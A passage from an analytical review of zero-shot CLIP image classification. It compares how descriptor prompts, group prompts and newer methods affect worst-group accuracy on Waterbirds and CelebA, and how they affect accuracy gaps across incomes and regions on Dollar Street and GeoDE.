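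RoboShot also has clear failures. With ALIGN, another image-and-text model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.3% to 41.0%, and average accuracy fell from 72.0% to 50.9%. The gap between the two narrowed from 21.7 points to 9.9, so this would look like a success if judged by the gap alone. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds improved, but average accuracy fell by nearly 9 points. On CelebA, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points with AltCLIP, a version of CLIP with a different text encoder.

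The choice of language model also matters. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 27.9% to 54.4% with ChatGPT's answers, 39.9% with GPT-2's, 36.5% with LLaMA's and 32.4% with Flan-T5's. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was not trained to answer questions, yet its answers added 12 points, which raises the question of how much an arbitrary direction would add. The experiment with the two halves can't settle this because it includes no random directions.

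### Naming the background in the prompt

A simpler idea is to mention the cue in the class texts. "Group prompts" do this with one text for each combination of bird and background, such as "waterbird with water background" and "waterbird with land background". CLIP predicts the bird named in whichever of the four texts best matches the image. Four papers report worst-group accuracy with and without group prompts for ViT-L/14, and three of them also report it for ResNet-50.

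| Dataset and backbone | Source | Class names | Group prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Adila and colleagues | 27.3 | 10.4 | −16.9 |
| | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.9 | 10.4 | −21.5 |
| | Zhu and colleagues | 26.5 | 25.4 | −1.1 |
| | Zhang and Ré | 25.7 | 27.4 | +1.7 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 35.4 | 49.8 | +14.5 |
| | Zhu and colleagues | 54.2 | 46.4 | −7.8 |
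| | Zhang and Ré | 36.6 | 55.9 | +19.3 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Adila and colleagues | 74.3 | 68.9 | −5.4 |
| | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 73.4 | 68.9 | −4.4 |
| | Zhu and colleagues | 27.0 | 66.9 | +39.9 |
| | Zhang and Ré | 62.1 | 72.4 | +10.3 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 69.7 | 70.6 | +0.9 |
| | Zhu and colleagues | 55.0 | 53.4 | −1.6 |
| | Zhang and Ré | 74.0 | 70.8 | −3.2 |

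The changes in accuracy range from a loss of 21.5 points to a gain of 39.9. For Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and CelebA with ViT-L/14, the papers clearly disagree on whether accuracy rises or falls. The gain of 39.9 points is mostly due to a low starting accuracy. All four papers report between 66.9% and 72.4% for ViT-L/14 on CelebA with group prompts, but their figures without them range from 27.0% to 74.3%.

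The pattern is reversed on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. The starting points are within about 6 points of each other, but the group prompts give either about 10% or about 26%. This gap may come from the wording of the prompts. Adila and colleagues write "waterbird with water background", while Zhu and colleagues write "a photo of a waterbird on land".

### Comparing birds against the same background

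Group prompts also have a weakness in how they score. Take an image of a landbird on water with these made-up scores (cosines multiplied by 100):

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 30.0 |
| Landbird on water | 29.9 |
| Landbird on land | 28.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 26.0 |

The first prompt has the highest score, so the answer is "waterbird". But the waterbird and landbird prompts score almost the same when both mention water, and the landbird prompt scores much higher when both mention land. Using only the highest of the four scores ignores the comparison between the two land prompts.

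An, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *PerceptionCLIP*, keep it. Their method first estimates the probability of each background $z$, then compares the classes separately for each background, and finally combines the results:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

In the example, CLIP's scores make water 93% likely. The probability of "waterbird" is 52% given water and 12% given land, which comes to 49.5% overall, so "landbird" narrowly wins. Because CLIP can misjudge the background, An and colleagues also divide the scores by a constant, the temperature, before estimating $p(z \mid x)$. This brings the two backgrounds' probabilities closer together. With a temperature of 5, water is only 64% likely and "landbird" wins with 62%.

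The method's prediction can differ from that of group prompts only because the method gives some weight to the other background. If it gave all the weight to the background in the best-scoring prompt, it would always predict the bird in that prompt.

For any one background, both class texts contain the same background words, such as "on water", so these words too can help only through their interaction with the class names. For example, once the text has mentioned water, the "water" in "waterbird" may add less to the embedding. An and colleagues similarly suspect that stating the background makes it easier for CLIP to match the object.

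The table shows their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds.

| Backgrounds in the text | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 47.3 | 26.8 | 44.6 |
| "on land", "on water" | 16.1 | 66.1 | 16.1 | 44.9 |
| The same two and nine others | 35.7 | 60.3 | 41.1 | 61.1 |

On Waterbirds, naming the two backgrounds that define the groups clearly helped with only one backbone, and with ViT-B/16 it lowered worst-group accuracy by almost 11 points. Adding nine more phrases, such as "in forest", "on beach" and "on a branch", gave gains of 13 to 20 points over prompts with no background, with every backbone. These gains are substantial, but adding phrases also means averaging over more texts, and the Waterbirds results include no random control. An and colleagues did run one on ImageNet, where random strings of the same length gave 0.9 of the 2.1 points that the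 method gained over a single template.

These results are probably better than they would be on new data, because An and colleagues ran the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments on the training sets and reported the best of four temperatures for each dataset. In the Waterbirds training set, the smallest group again has only 56 images.

Worst-group accuracy for ViT-L/14 is nearly unchanged, but it doesn't reflect two changes in the classifier's behavior. Without background text, the 44.6% corresponds to 25 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The 44.9% in the next row isn't a whole number of images in that group, but it matches 475 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, which must have become the worst group. Before, the classifier must have got at least 60% of those right to reach its average accuracy of 90.6%. Accuracy on waterbirds on water therefore fell by at least 15 points, to no more than the accuracy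 on waterbirds on land. The background no longer helps the classifier recognize waterbirds on water, which is what people want from such a method, but the classifier also now answers "landbird" too often.

On CelebA, where the spurious cue is gender, adding "female" and "male" to the texts raised worst-group accuracy from 73.9% to 80.4% with ResNet-50 but lowered it from 77.4% to 74.3% with ViT-L/14. Adding age and race as well raised it to 82.5% with ResNet-50 and 80.8% with ViT-L/14.

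One experiment in the paper does compare meaningful text with random text on Waterbirds. An and colleagues separated the bird from the background in each test image, then used heat maps to measure how strongly each region influenced the probability of the right class. With ViT-B/32, the bird's share of that influence was 62.8% with no background text, 62.3% with a random string, 62.6% with the wrong background and 66.3% with the correct one. Only the correct text raised the bird's share, so the gain came from the text's meaning rather than its length. The effect is small, though, and the correct background came from the dataset's labels, not from CLIP's own guess. The text also described the background rather than the bird, so the result doesn't show that descriptors such as "webbed feet" reduce reliance on the background.

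### Newer methods rely on more than text

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compare the earlier methods with their own Density-Aware Translation (DAT), published in 2026, and with TIE, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025. TIE shifts each image embedding along a direction given by a text about the cue. It requires a background label for every test image, while a variant called TIE* uses labels predicted by CLIP. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

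| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 41.4 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| RoboShot | 54.4 | 45.2 | 69.6 |
| PerceptionCLIP | 59.8 | 54.1 | 48.2 |
| TIE* (CLIP guesses the background) | 61.2 | 61.6 | 34.1 |
| TIE | 71.4 | 78.8 | 53.0 |
| DAT* (CLIP guesses the background) | 64.0 | 79.8 | 63.7 |
| DAT | 75.1 | 83.3 | 75.1 |

The worst-group accuracy of 69.6% that RoboShot reports for ResNet-50 is unreliable. The paper also gives an average accuracy of 96.1% and a gap of 42.5 points, which would make the worst-group accuracy 53.6%.

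TIE scores 10 to 19 points higher when it is given the background than when it has to predict it. With ResNet-50, the version that predicts the background does slightly worse than plain class names. The advantage of these methods over text alone therefore comes partly from information that a zero-shot user wouldn't normally have.

DAT goes further and uses a set of reference images for every combination of class and background (a group). For each group, it computes a ratio $D$, the test image's distance from the reference images divided by the distance between the reference images. It then divides CLIP's similarity between the test image and the group's prompt by $D^{\lambda}$, which lowers the score for groups whose images look unlike the test image. Even DAT*, which guesses the backgrounds, needs reference images with class labels.

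On Waterbirds, DAT sets $\lambda$ to 10, so a 1% difference in $D$ changes a score by about 10%. For a cosine of 0.28, this is nearly 0.03, more than the text usually contributes to the lead of one bird over another. The reference images therefore probably determine most of the answers. DAT uses 56 per group, which includes every waterbird on land in the training set. Its high scores are good evidence that labelled images help, but they are weak evidence about the effect of text.

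On CelebA, DAT with a smaller $\lambda$ raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to 84.9% for ViT-L/14 but barely changed it for ViT-B/32 (78.9% to 78.5%).

### The baselines disagree

All these gains are relative to CLIP with plain class names, and the papers report very different worst-group accuracies for that starting point.

| Dataset and backbone | An and colleagues | Zhang and Ré | Adila and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Range |
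|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 16.1 | 36.6 | – | 54.2 | 35.4 | 38 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 27.9 | 47.0 | 41.4 | 19 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 44.6 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 19 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 73.9 | 74.0 | – | 55.0 | 69.7 | 19 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 27.0 | 73.4 | 50 |

An and colleagues used the training images, which accounts for some of the spread. Without their column, the range is still 19 points for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and 47 points for ViT-L/14 on CelebA. Group weights affect only the average, so they can't explain the remaining spread.

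The most likely cause is the wording of the classes. For CelebA, An and colleagues write "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair". Zhu and colleagues call the same class "not blond", and a prompt with that phrase would contain the word "blond", which could easily confuse CLIP. If wording is the cause, these ranges show that an ordinary choice of words can change worst-group accuracy as much as a method designed to improve it.

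When papers report the same results, one may have copied them from another. Zhu and colleagues' Waterbirds results for ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101, including average accuracy, are identical to Zhang and Ré's. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reprints Zhang and Ré's baselines in one table and those of Adila and colleagues in another.

The same problem affects classifiers trained on labels. In *Clarify*, people look at a trained classifier's mistakes and describe them in a few words, such as "forest". The system uses CLIP to find the training images that match the description, then retrains the classifier's last layer to do well on both those images and the rest. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% with the best description from each of 26 non-experts. The paper reports two results for ordinary training of the last layer on the same backbone, 7.9%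 from Zhang and Ré and 63.4% from a new run, so the descriptions added about 62 or 6 points, depending on the baseline.

A gain of a few points can still be real if one paper measures the baseline and the method with the same images and prompt wording, but it may not hold with different wording. Boosting a bird's "true characteristics" in RoboShot added about 2.5 points on Waterbirds, while the baselines for the same two backbones each vary by 19 points.

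Larger gains are also uncertain because baseline results vary between papers. The full RoboShot method raised worst-group accuracy with ViT-B/32 from 27.9% to 54.4%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, Zhang and Ré, and An and colleagues all report between 41% and 47% for the same backbone without any correction, so a different baseline could account for half to three quarters of that gain. An experiment to measure how descriptors affect CLIP's use of the background would have to try several wordings of the class names, add descriptors and random strings to each, and report the accuracy of all four groups.

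## Do descriptors narrow accuracy gaps between regions, incomes and cultures?

CLIP recognises the same kind of object less reliably in some parts of the world than in others. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) measured this on Dollar Street, about 38,000 photographs of household objects and activities from 63 countries, labelled with each household's monthly income. In an image search, CLIP found more than 80% of the toilets and wardrobes in the richest homes and less than 15% of those in the poorest.

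Web captions probably pair the word "toilet" mostly with flush toilets. A descriptor that mentions a pit latrine could therefore narrow the accuracy gap, and one that mentions a porcelain bowl could widen it. Descriptors can't fix every cause of the gap, because they can't add detail that a dark photograph lacks. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) links CLIP's gaps on Dollar Street to texture, partly hidden objects and darker lighting.

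### Rewriting the wedding

Menon and Vondrick found that both plain CLIP and their own method recognised mainly Western weddings. GPT-3's descriptor list contributed to the problem by including a groom in a tuxedo. Menon and Vondrick wrote four more versions of the list by hand, for West African, Chinese, Japanese and North Indian weddings, replacing Western details with local ones such as a dashiki or a kimono. They then added "wedding" to ImageNet's classes, removed the overlapping class "bridegroom", and collected ten photographs of each of the four traditions.

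An image counts as a wedding if any of the five lists beats every other class. The score is therefore

$$s(\text{wedding}, x) = \max_{j=1,\dots,5}\ \frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{d \in D_j}\phi(d,x)$$

where $D_1$ is GPT-3's original list and $D_2$ to $D_5$ are the rewritten ones. With a ResNet-50 backbone, Menon and Vondrick report much higher accuracy than CLIP's on these photographs.

The scoring rule makes this result hard to interpret. The original list is one of the five, so the new score can never be lower than the old one, and any wedding the original list got right stays right whatever the other four contain. Four lists of random words might also have raised accuracy, but Menon and Vondrick didn't run that control.

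They also don't report how many other images the classifier now mistakes for weddings. For example, some photographs in ImageNet's kimono class may now match the Japanese wedding list best. The set is also small, so one photograph changes the accuracy for a tradition by ten points. The experiment does show that a person can notice a narrow assumption in a list and change the classifier's answers by rewriting the list, but the person has to know which traditions are missing.

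### Descriptors and random strings on household objects

*Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) ran the missing control on a larger scale, using Dollar Street and GeoDE, another dataset of everyday objects from several world regions. Every method it compared, including plain class names, averages over OpenAI's 80 hand-written templates. CHiLS, an earlier method, adds subclasses, such as kinds of pear, and uses the best match among them. "Top 16", the paper's own method, averages only the 16 descriptions closest to the image. The table gives accuracy with a ViT-B/16 backbone.

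| Method | Dollar Street, all | Dollar Street, worst income group | Dollar Street, worst region | GeoDE, all | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 51.51 | 34.76 | 42.43 | 90.15 | 86.63 |
| DCLIP | 49.78 | 32.91 | 41.08 | 91.31 | 88.14 |
| WaffleCLIP | 51.37 | 34.97 | 42.71 | 91.59 | 89.06 |
| CHiLS | 51.68 | 33.90 | 42.20 | 90.96 | 87.90 |
| Top 16 | 52.70 | 37.21 | 44.04 | 91.75 | 89.12 |

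On Dollar Street, DCLIP lowered accuracy for the worst-performing income group, presumably the poorest, by almost two points, while random strings barely changed it. Overall accuracy fell by about as much with DCLIP, so the loss wasn't specific to that group. The group's accuracy was 16.8 points below the overall figure with class names and 16.9 points below it with DCLIP.

On GeoDE, DCLIP raised accuracy in the worst region by 1.5 points, but random strings raised it by 2.4 points. DCLIP's gain therefore does not show that descriptors help underserved regions.

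The top-16 method did best in every column, and it brought the worst income group to within 15.5 points of the overall figure. This advantage didn't carry over fully to BLIP-2, a 2023 image-and-text model, where the worst income group scored 31.9% with class names, 32.0% with DCLIP, 32.8% with the top-16 method and 33.1% with random strings. The top-16 method left that group 19.2 points below the overall figure, compared with 19.0 for class names.

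Moayeri and colleagues also tested datasets in which objects appear in different states, such as whole or sliced, and datasets whose classes combine several subclasses. DCLIP lowered ViT-B/16 accuracy from 66.7% to 63.7% on the first kind and from 78.2% to 77.8% on the second. The top-16 method raised it to 67.9% and 79.5%, respectively.

### Nine more datasets with strong templates

To check that their method wasn't tailored to these datasets, Moayeri and colleagues fixed its settings and then tested it on nine others. These were ImageNet, four of its variants, and datasets of food, flowers, aircraft and pets. None of them has labels for region or income, so the researchers report accuracy on the hardest fifth of the classes instead.

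| Method (ViT-B/16) | Average of nine | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Oxford Pets | Hardest fifth of classes, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 60.74 | 68.48 | 66.09 | 92.72 | 28.96 |
| DCLIP | 61.64 | 68.85 | 70.69 | 92.23 | 28.69 |
| WaffleCLIP | 61.05 | 68.44 | 66.87 | 92.03 | 27.74 |
| Top 16 | 62.55 | 69.94 | 70.69 | 92.26 | 30.46 |

(CHiLS scored close to zero on ImageNet and its variants, which Moayeri and colleagues attribute to rounding errors with so many classes.)

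When both sides of the comparison use 80 templates, random strings add nothing on ImageNet and 0.3 points on average. DCLIP adds 0.9 points on average, but only 0.4 when flowers are excluded. Neither method helps the hardest classes, and random strings lower accuracy on them by more than a point. Higher average accuracy therefore didn't come with smaller differences between classes.

### Why averaging works against an Arctic fox

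Moayeri and colleagues blame the averaging of text vectors. CLIP with plain class names recognises 84.5% of typical foxes but only 52.0% of Arctic foxes, whose white fur makes them look more like wolves. It recognises 97.3% of typical pears but only 30.3% of puréed ones. Averaging gives each class a single vector, which tends to lie near the typical member of the class. A description such as "arctic fox" can match an image well and still have little effect, because it is averaged with many others.

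In this made-up example, each class has four descriptions and the image shows an Arctic fox:

| Class | Scores of the four descriptions | Average of all four | Average of the best two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.32, 0.30, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.270 | 0.310 |
| Wolf | 0.29, 0.28, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.280 | 0.285 |

The image fits two of the fox descriptions very well and two badly, while it fits all the wolf descriptions moderately well. Averaging all four gives "wolf", and averaging the best two gives "fox". The general rule is

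$$s_k(c,x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d \in T_k(c,x)} \phi(d,x)$$

where $T_k(c,x)$ contains the $k$ descriptions of class $c$ closest to image $x$. If $k$ covers the whole list, this is DCLIP's average, and if $k$ is 1, it is the maximum. For values in between, the descriptions that count differ from image to image, so a class no longer has one fixed vector and the boundary between two classes can bend.

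Moayeri and colleagues show that ImageNet classes with more varied images tend to have lower accuracy. They call the correlation strong. It ranges from −0.28 to −0.72, depending on which models measure the variety and classify the images. It is weakest when CLIP does both.

### Separating the scoring rule from the descriptions

The top-16 method differs from DCLIP in its texts as well as its scoring. For each object, Vicuna, an open language model, lists kinds, possible states, visual features, nearby objects and likely backgrounds. The method also adds general attributes, including region, country and income level, which gives each class hundreds of texts.

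To isolate the effect of the scoring rule, the researchers kept these texts fixed and varied $k$ from 1 to 128. As $k$ fell from the full average, accuracy rose overall and rose much more on the hardest 5% of classes. Below a certain point, overall accuracy started to fall while accuracy on the hardest classes kept improving.

The trade-off arises because a small $k$ makes each class's score depend on only a few texts. This helps with the Arctic fox, but one misleading description of a wrong class can also lead the classifier to choose that class. A user can choose $k$ according to which errors matter more, or blend the top-$k$ score with the full average for finer control.

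The sweep is good evidence that averaging lowers accuracy on unusual examples. It doesn't show that the descriptions have to be true or even meaningful, since every value of $k$ used the same meaningful texts. Moayeri and colleagues tested random strings only with averaging. Scoring an equally large pool of random strings by its 16 best matches would show how much of the gain depends on meaning.

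The extra texts also include cues that people usually want a classifier to ignore. If "bed" comes with a list of backgrounds and nearby objects, the best-matching texts for a photograph may describe the room rather than the bed. Moayeri and colleagues noticed a related problem, that Vicuna lists "rug" as an object found near beds although "rug" is itself a class. They call the 16 texts a faithful explanation because the score uses exactly those texts. But the texts for one photograph of a clock included "ticking on a table", which describes a sound that a photograph can't show.

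### Descriptions written for each country

In *Incorporating Geo-Diverse Knowledge into Prompting for Increased Geographical Robustness in Object Recognition*, Buettner, Malakouti and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 what an object looks like in a particular country. For a home in Jordan, the answer included "sandy colored stucco walls". They compared these descriptors with general ones, and with a prompt that only names the country, such as "a photo of a stove in Burundi". The table shows their results for 95 Dollar Street classes, weighted equally.

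| Text | Africa, ViT-B/32 | Africa, ViT-B/16 | Africa, ResNet-50 | Europe's lead, ViT-B/32 | Europe's lead, ViT-B/16 | Europe's lead, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a" | 43.7 | 46.9 | 38.0 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| General descriptors | 44.3 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 13.0 | 15.4 | 14.6 |
| Country name | 45.2 | 49.6 | 43.4 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| Country-specific descriptors | 45.2 | 49.6 | 41.1 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 15.1 |
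| Country name and descriptors | 45.3 | 50.8 | 43.0 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 13.4 |

Country-specific descriptors beat general ones in Africa by 0.2 to 0.9 points. They helped at least as much in Europe, so Europe's lead over Africa was slightly larger than with general descriptors. Naming the country narrowed the lead most with all three backbones, although with the two ViT models part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy in Europe.

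Buettner and colleagues found that general descriptors raised accuracy in Africa, while Moayeri and colleagues found that they lowered it in the worst-performing region. A likely reason is that the baselines differed, since Buettner and colleagues used one template and Moayeri and colleagues used 80. The two teams also selected different classes.

Combining country names and descriptors improved on general descriptors in 48 of the 63 countries with ViT-B/16, and overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 55.8%. On GeoNet, which compares images from the United States and Asia, country-specific descriptors beat general ones in Asia by 1.1 points with ViT-B/32 and by 0.3 with the other backbones. The country-specific prompts all require knowing each photograph's country in advance. Buettner and colleagues don't compare them with random text or descriptions of the wrong country.

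Another of their experiments comes close to a wrong-country test. It trains soft prompts, which are vectors that replace the words of a template, on 16 European photographs per class. A penalty keeps each class embedding near the average embedding of GPT-3's descriptions for a chosen set of countries. With ViT-B/16, the best existing soft-prompt method scored 54.4% in Africa.

| Countries whose descriptions guide training | Accuracy in Africa |
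|---|---|
| 49 in Africa, Asia and the Americas | 57.2 |
| 18 in Africa | 57.0 |
| 9 in the Americas | 56.9 |
| 14 in Europe | 55.8 |

Descriptions of American countries helped with African photographs as much as descriptions of African countries did, and descriptions of European countries gave half the gain. Most of the improvement therefore can't depend on knowing how objects look in Africa. The descriptions may keep the prompts from fitting the European photographs too closely, and less specific text might do the same.

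The income results are mixed as well. The accuracy gap between high-income and low-income homes was 26.8 points with ordinary soft prompts and 26.5 with the full set of descriptions. The latter gap was 2.7 points smaller than with the best existing method.

### Adding "poor", "rich" or neither

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, include a partial control for meaning. They searched Dollar Street for images of each topic. For a topic with $N$ images, the search returns the $N$ best matches, and recall is the share of the topic's images found. They added a country's name to the prompt, or a phrase such as "from a poor country", "from a wealthy region" or just "from a home". The table shows the change in recall for a multilingual relative of CLIP.

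| Added text | Poorest quarter of images | Richest quarter of images |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a poor country | +9.7 | −22.5 |
| "Poor" and synonyms | +7.2 | −15.7 |
| "Rich" and synonyms | +2.9 | −6.6 |
| Neutral phrase | +1.5 | −5.2 |

Recall started at about 22% for the poorest quarter and 44% for the richest. Calling the place poor raised recall to about 30% for the poorest quarter and lowered it to about 28% for the richest. This slightly reversed the gap, but mainly by making the search worse for rich households. The number of results is fixed, so each additional image from a poor home displaces another image.

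The meaning of the phrase clearly matters, because "poor" has a much larger effect than "rich". Yet even "rich" moved both groups in the same direction. Nwatu and colleagues suggest that any added detail draws the model away from its standard picture of an object. With OpenAI's own ViT-B/32, recall on the poorer half of the images rose from 25.4% to 30.0% with "poor", 28.1% with "rich" and 28.3% with a neutral phrase, so text that says nothing about income gave more than half of the gain. (For the multilingual model, the overall effects of "rich" and neutral phrases weren't statistically significant.)

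### Newer encoders and descriptions of function

Better encoders alone have not closed the gap. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% with SigLIP to 55.2% with a SigLIP 2 model of the same size, but it found very minor benefits or none when it broke the results down by income. *STAMP* (2026), which develops a way to predict how well models handle unfamiliar images, finds that the models its method rates highest do better for all income groups, but the improvement is larger for richer households. Neither paper tested descriptors.

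Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, replaced the name of each object with a description of its function. For example, "bed" became "object that provides a place to sleep", which covers a straw mat as well as a bed frame. In image search, the gap in recall between images from richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 points with CLIP and 11 with SigLIP 2.

With CLIP, overall recall also fell, which makes the smaller gap less impressive, since a text that matched nothing would have no gap at all. Keeping the name and adding the function, as in "A dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", was more promising. For CLIP, this raised recall markedly in poorer homes and lowered it slightly in richer ones. The text resembles a class descriptor, but the added part describes a use instead of a visible feature. The comparison did not include a neutral or random addition,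 although such an addition was enough to shift recall towards poorer homes in the earlier search experiment.

Dollar Street's labels are also part of the problem. When Nwatu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the labels with the objects in the photographs, about 38% didn't match. One photograph from Malawi is labelled "toothpaste" but shows charcoal, which the household uses to clean teeth. A descriptor about a tube with a cap would make that image harder to classify as toothpaste, and a classifier that correctly recognised charcoal would count as wrong.
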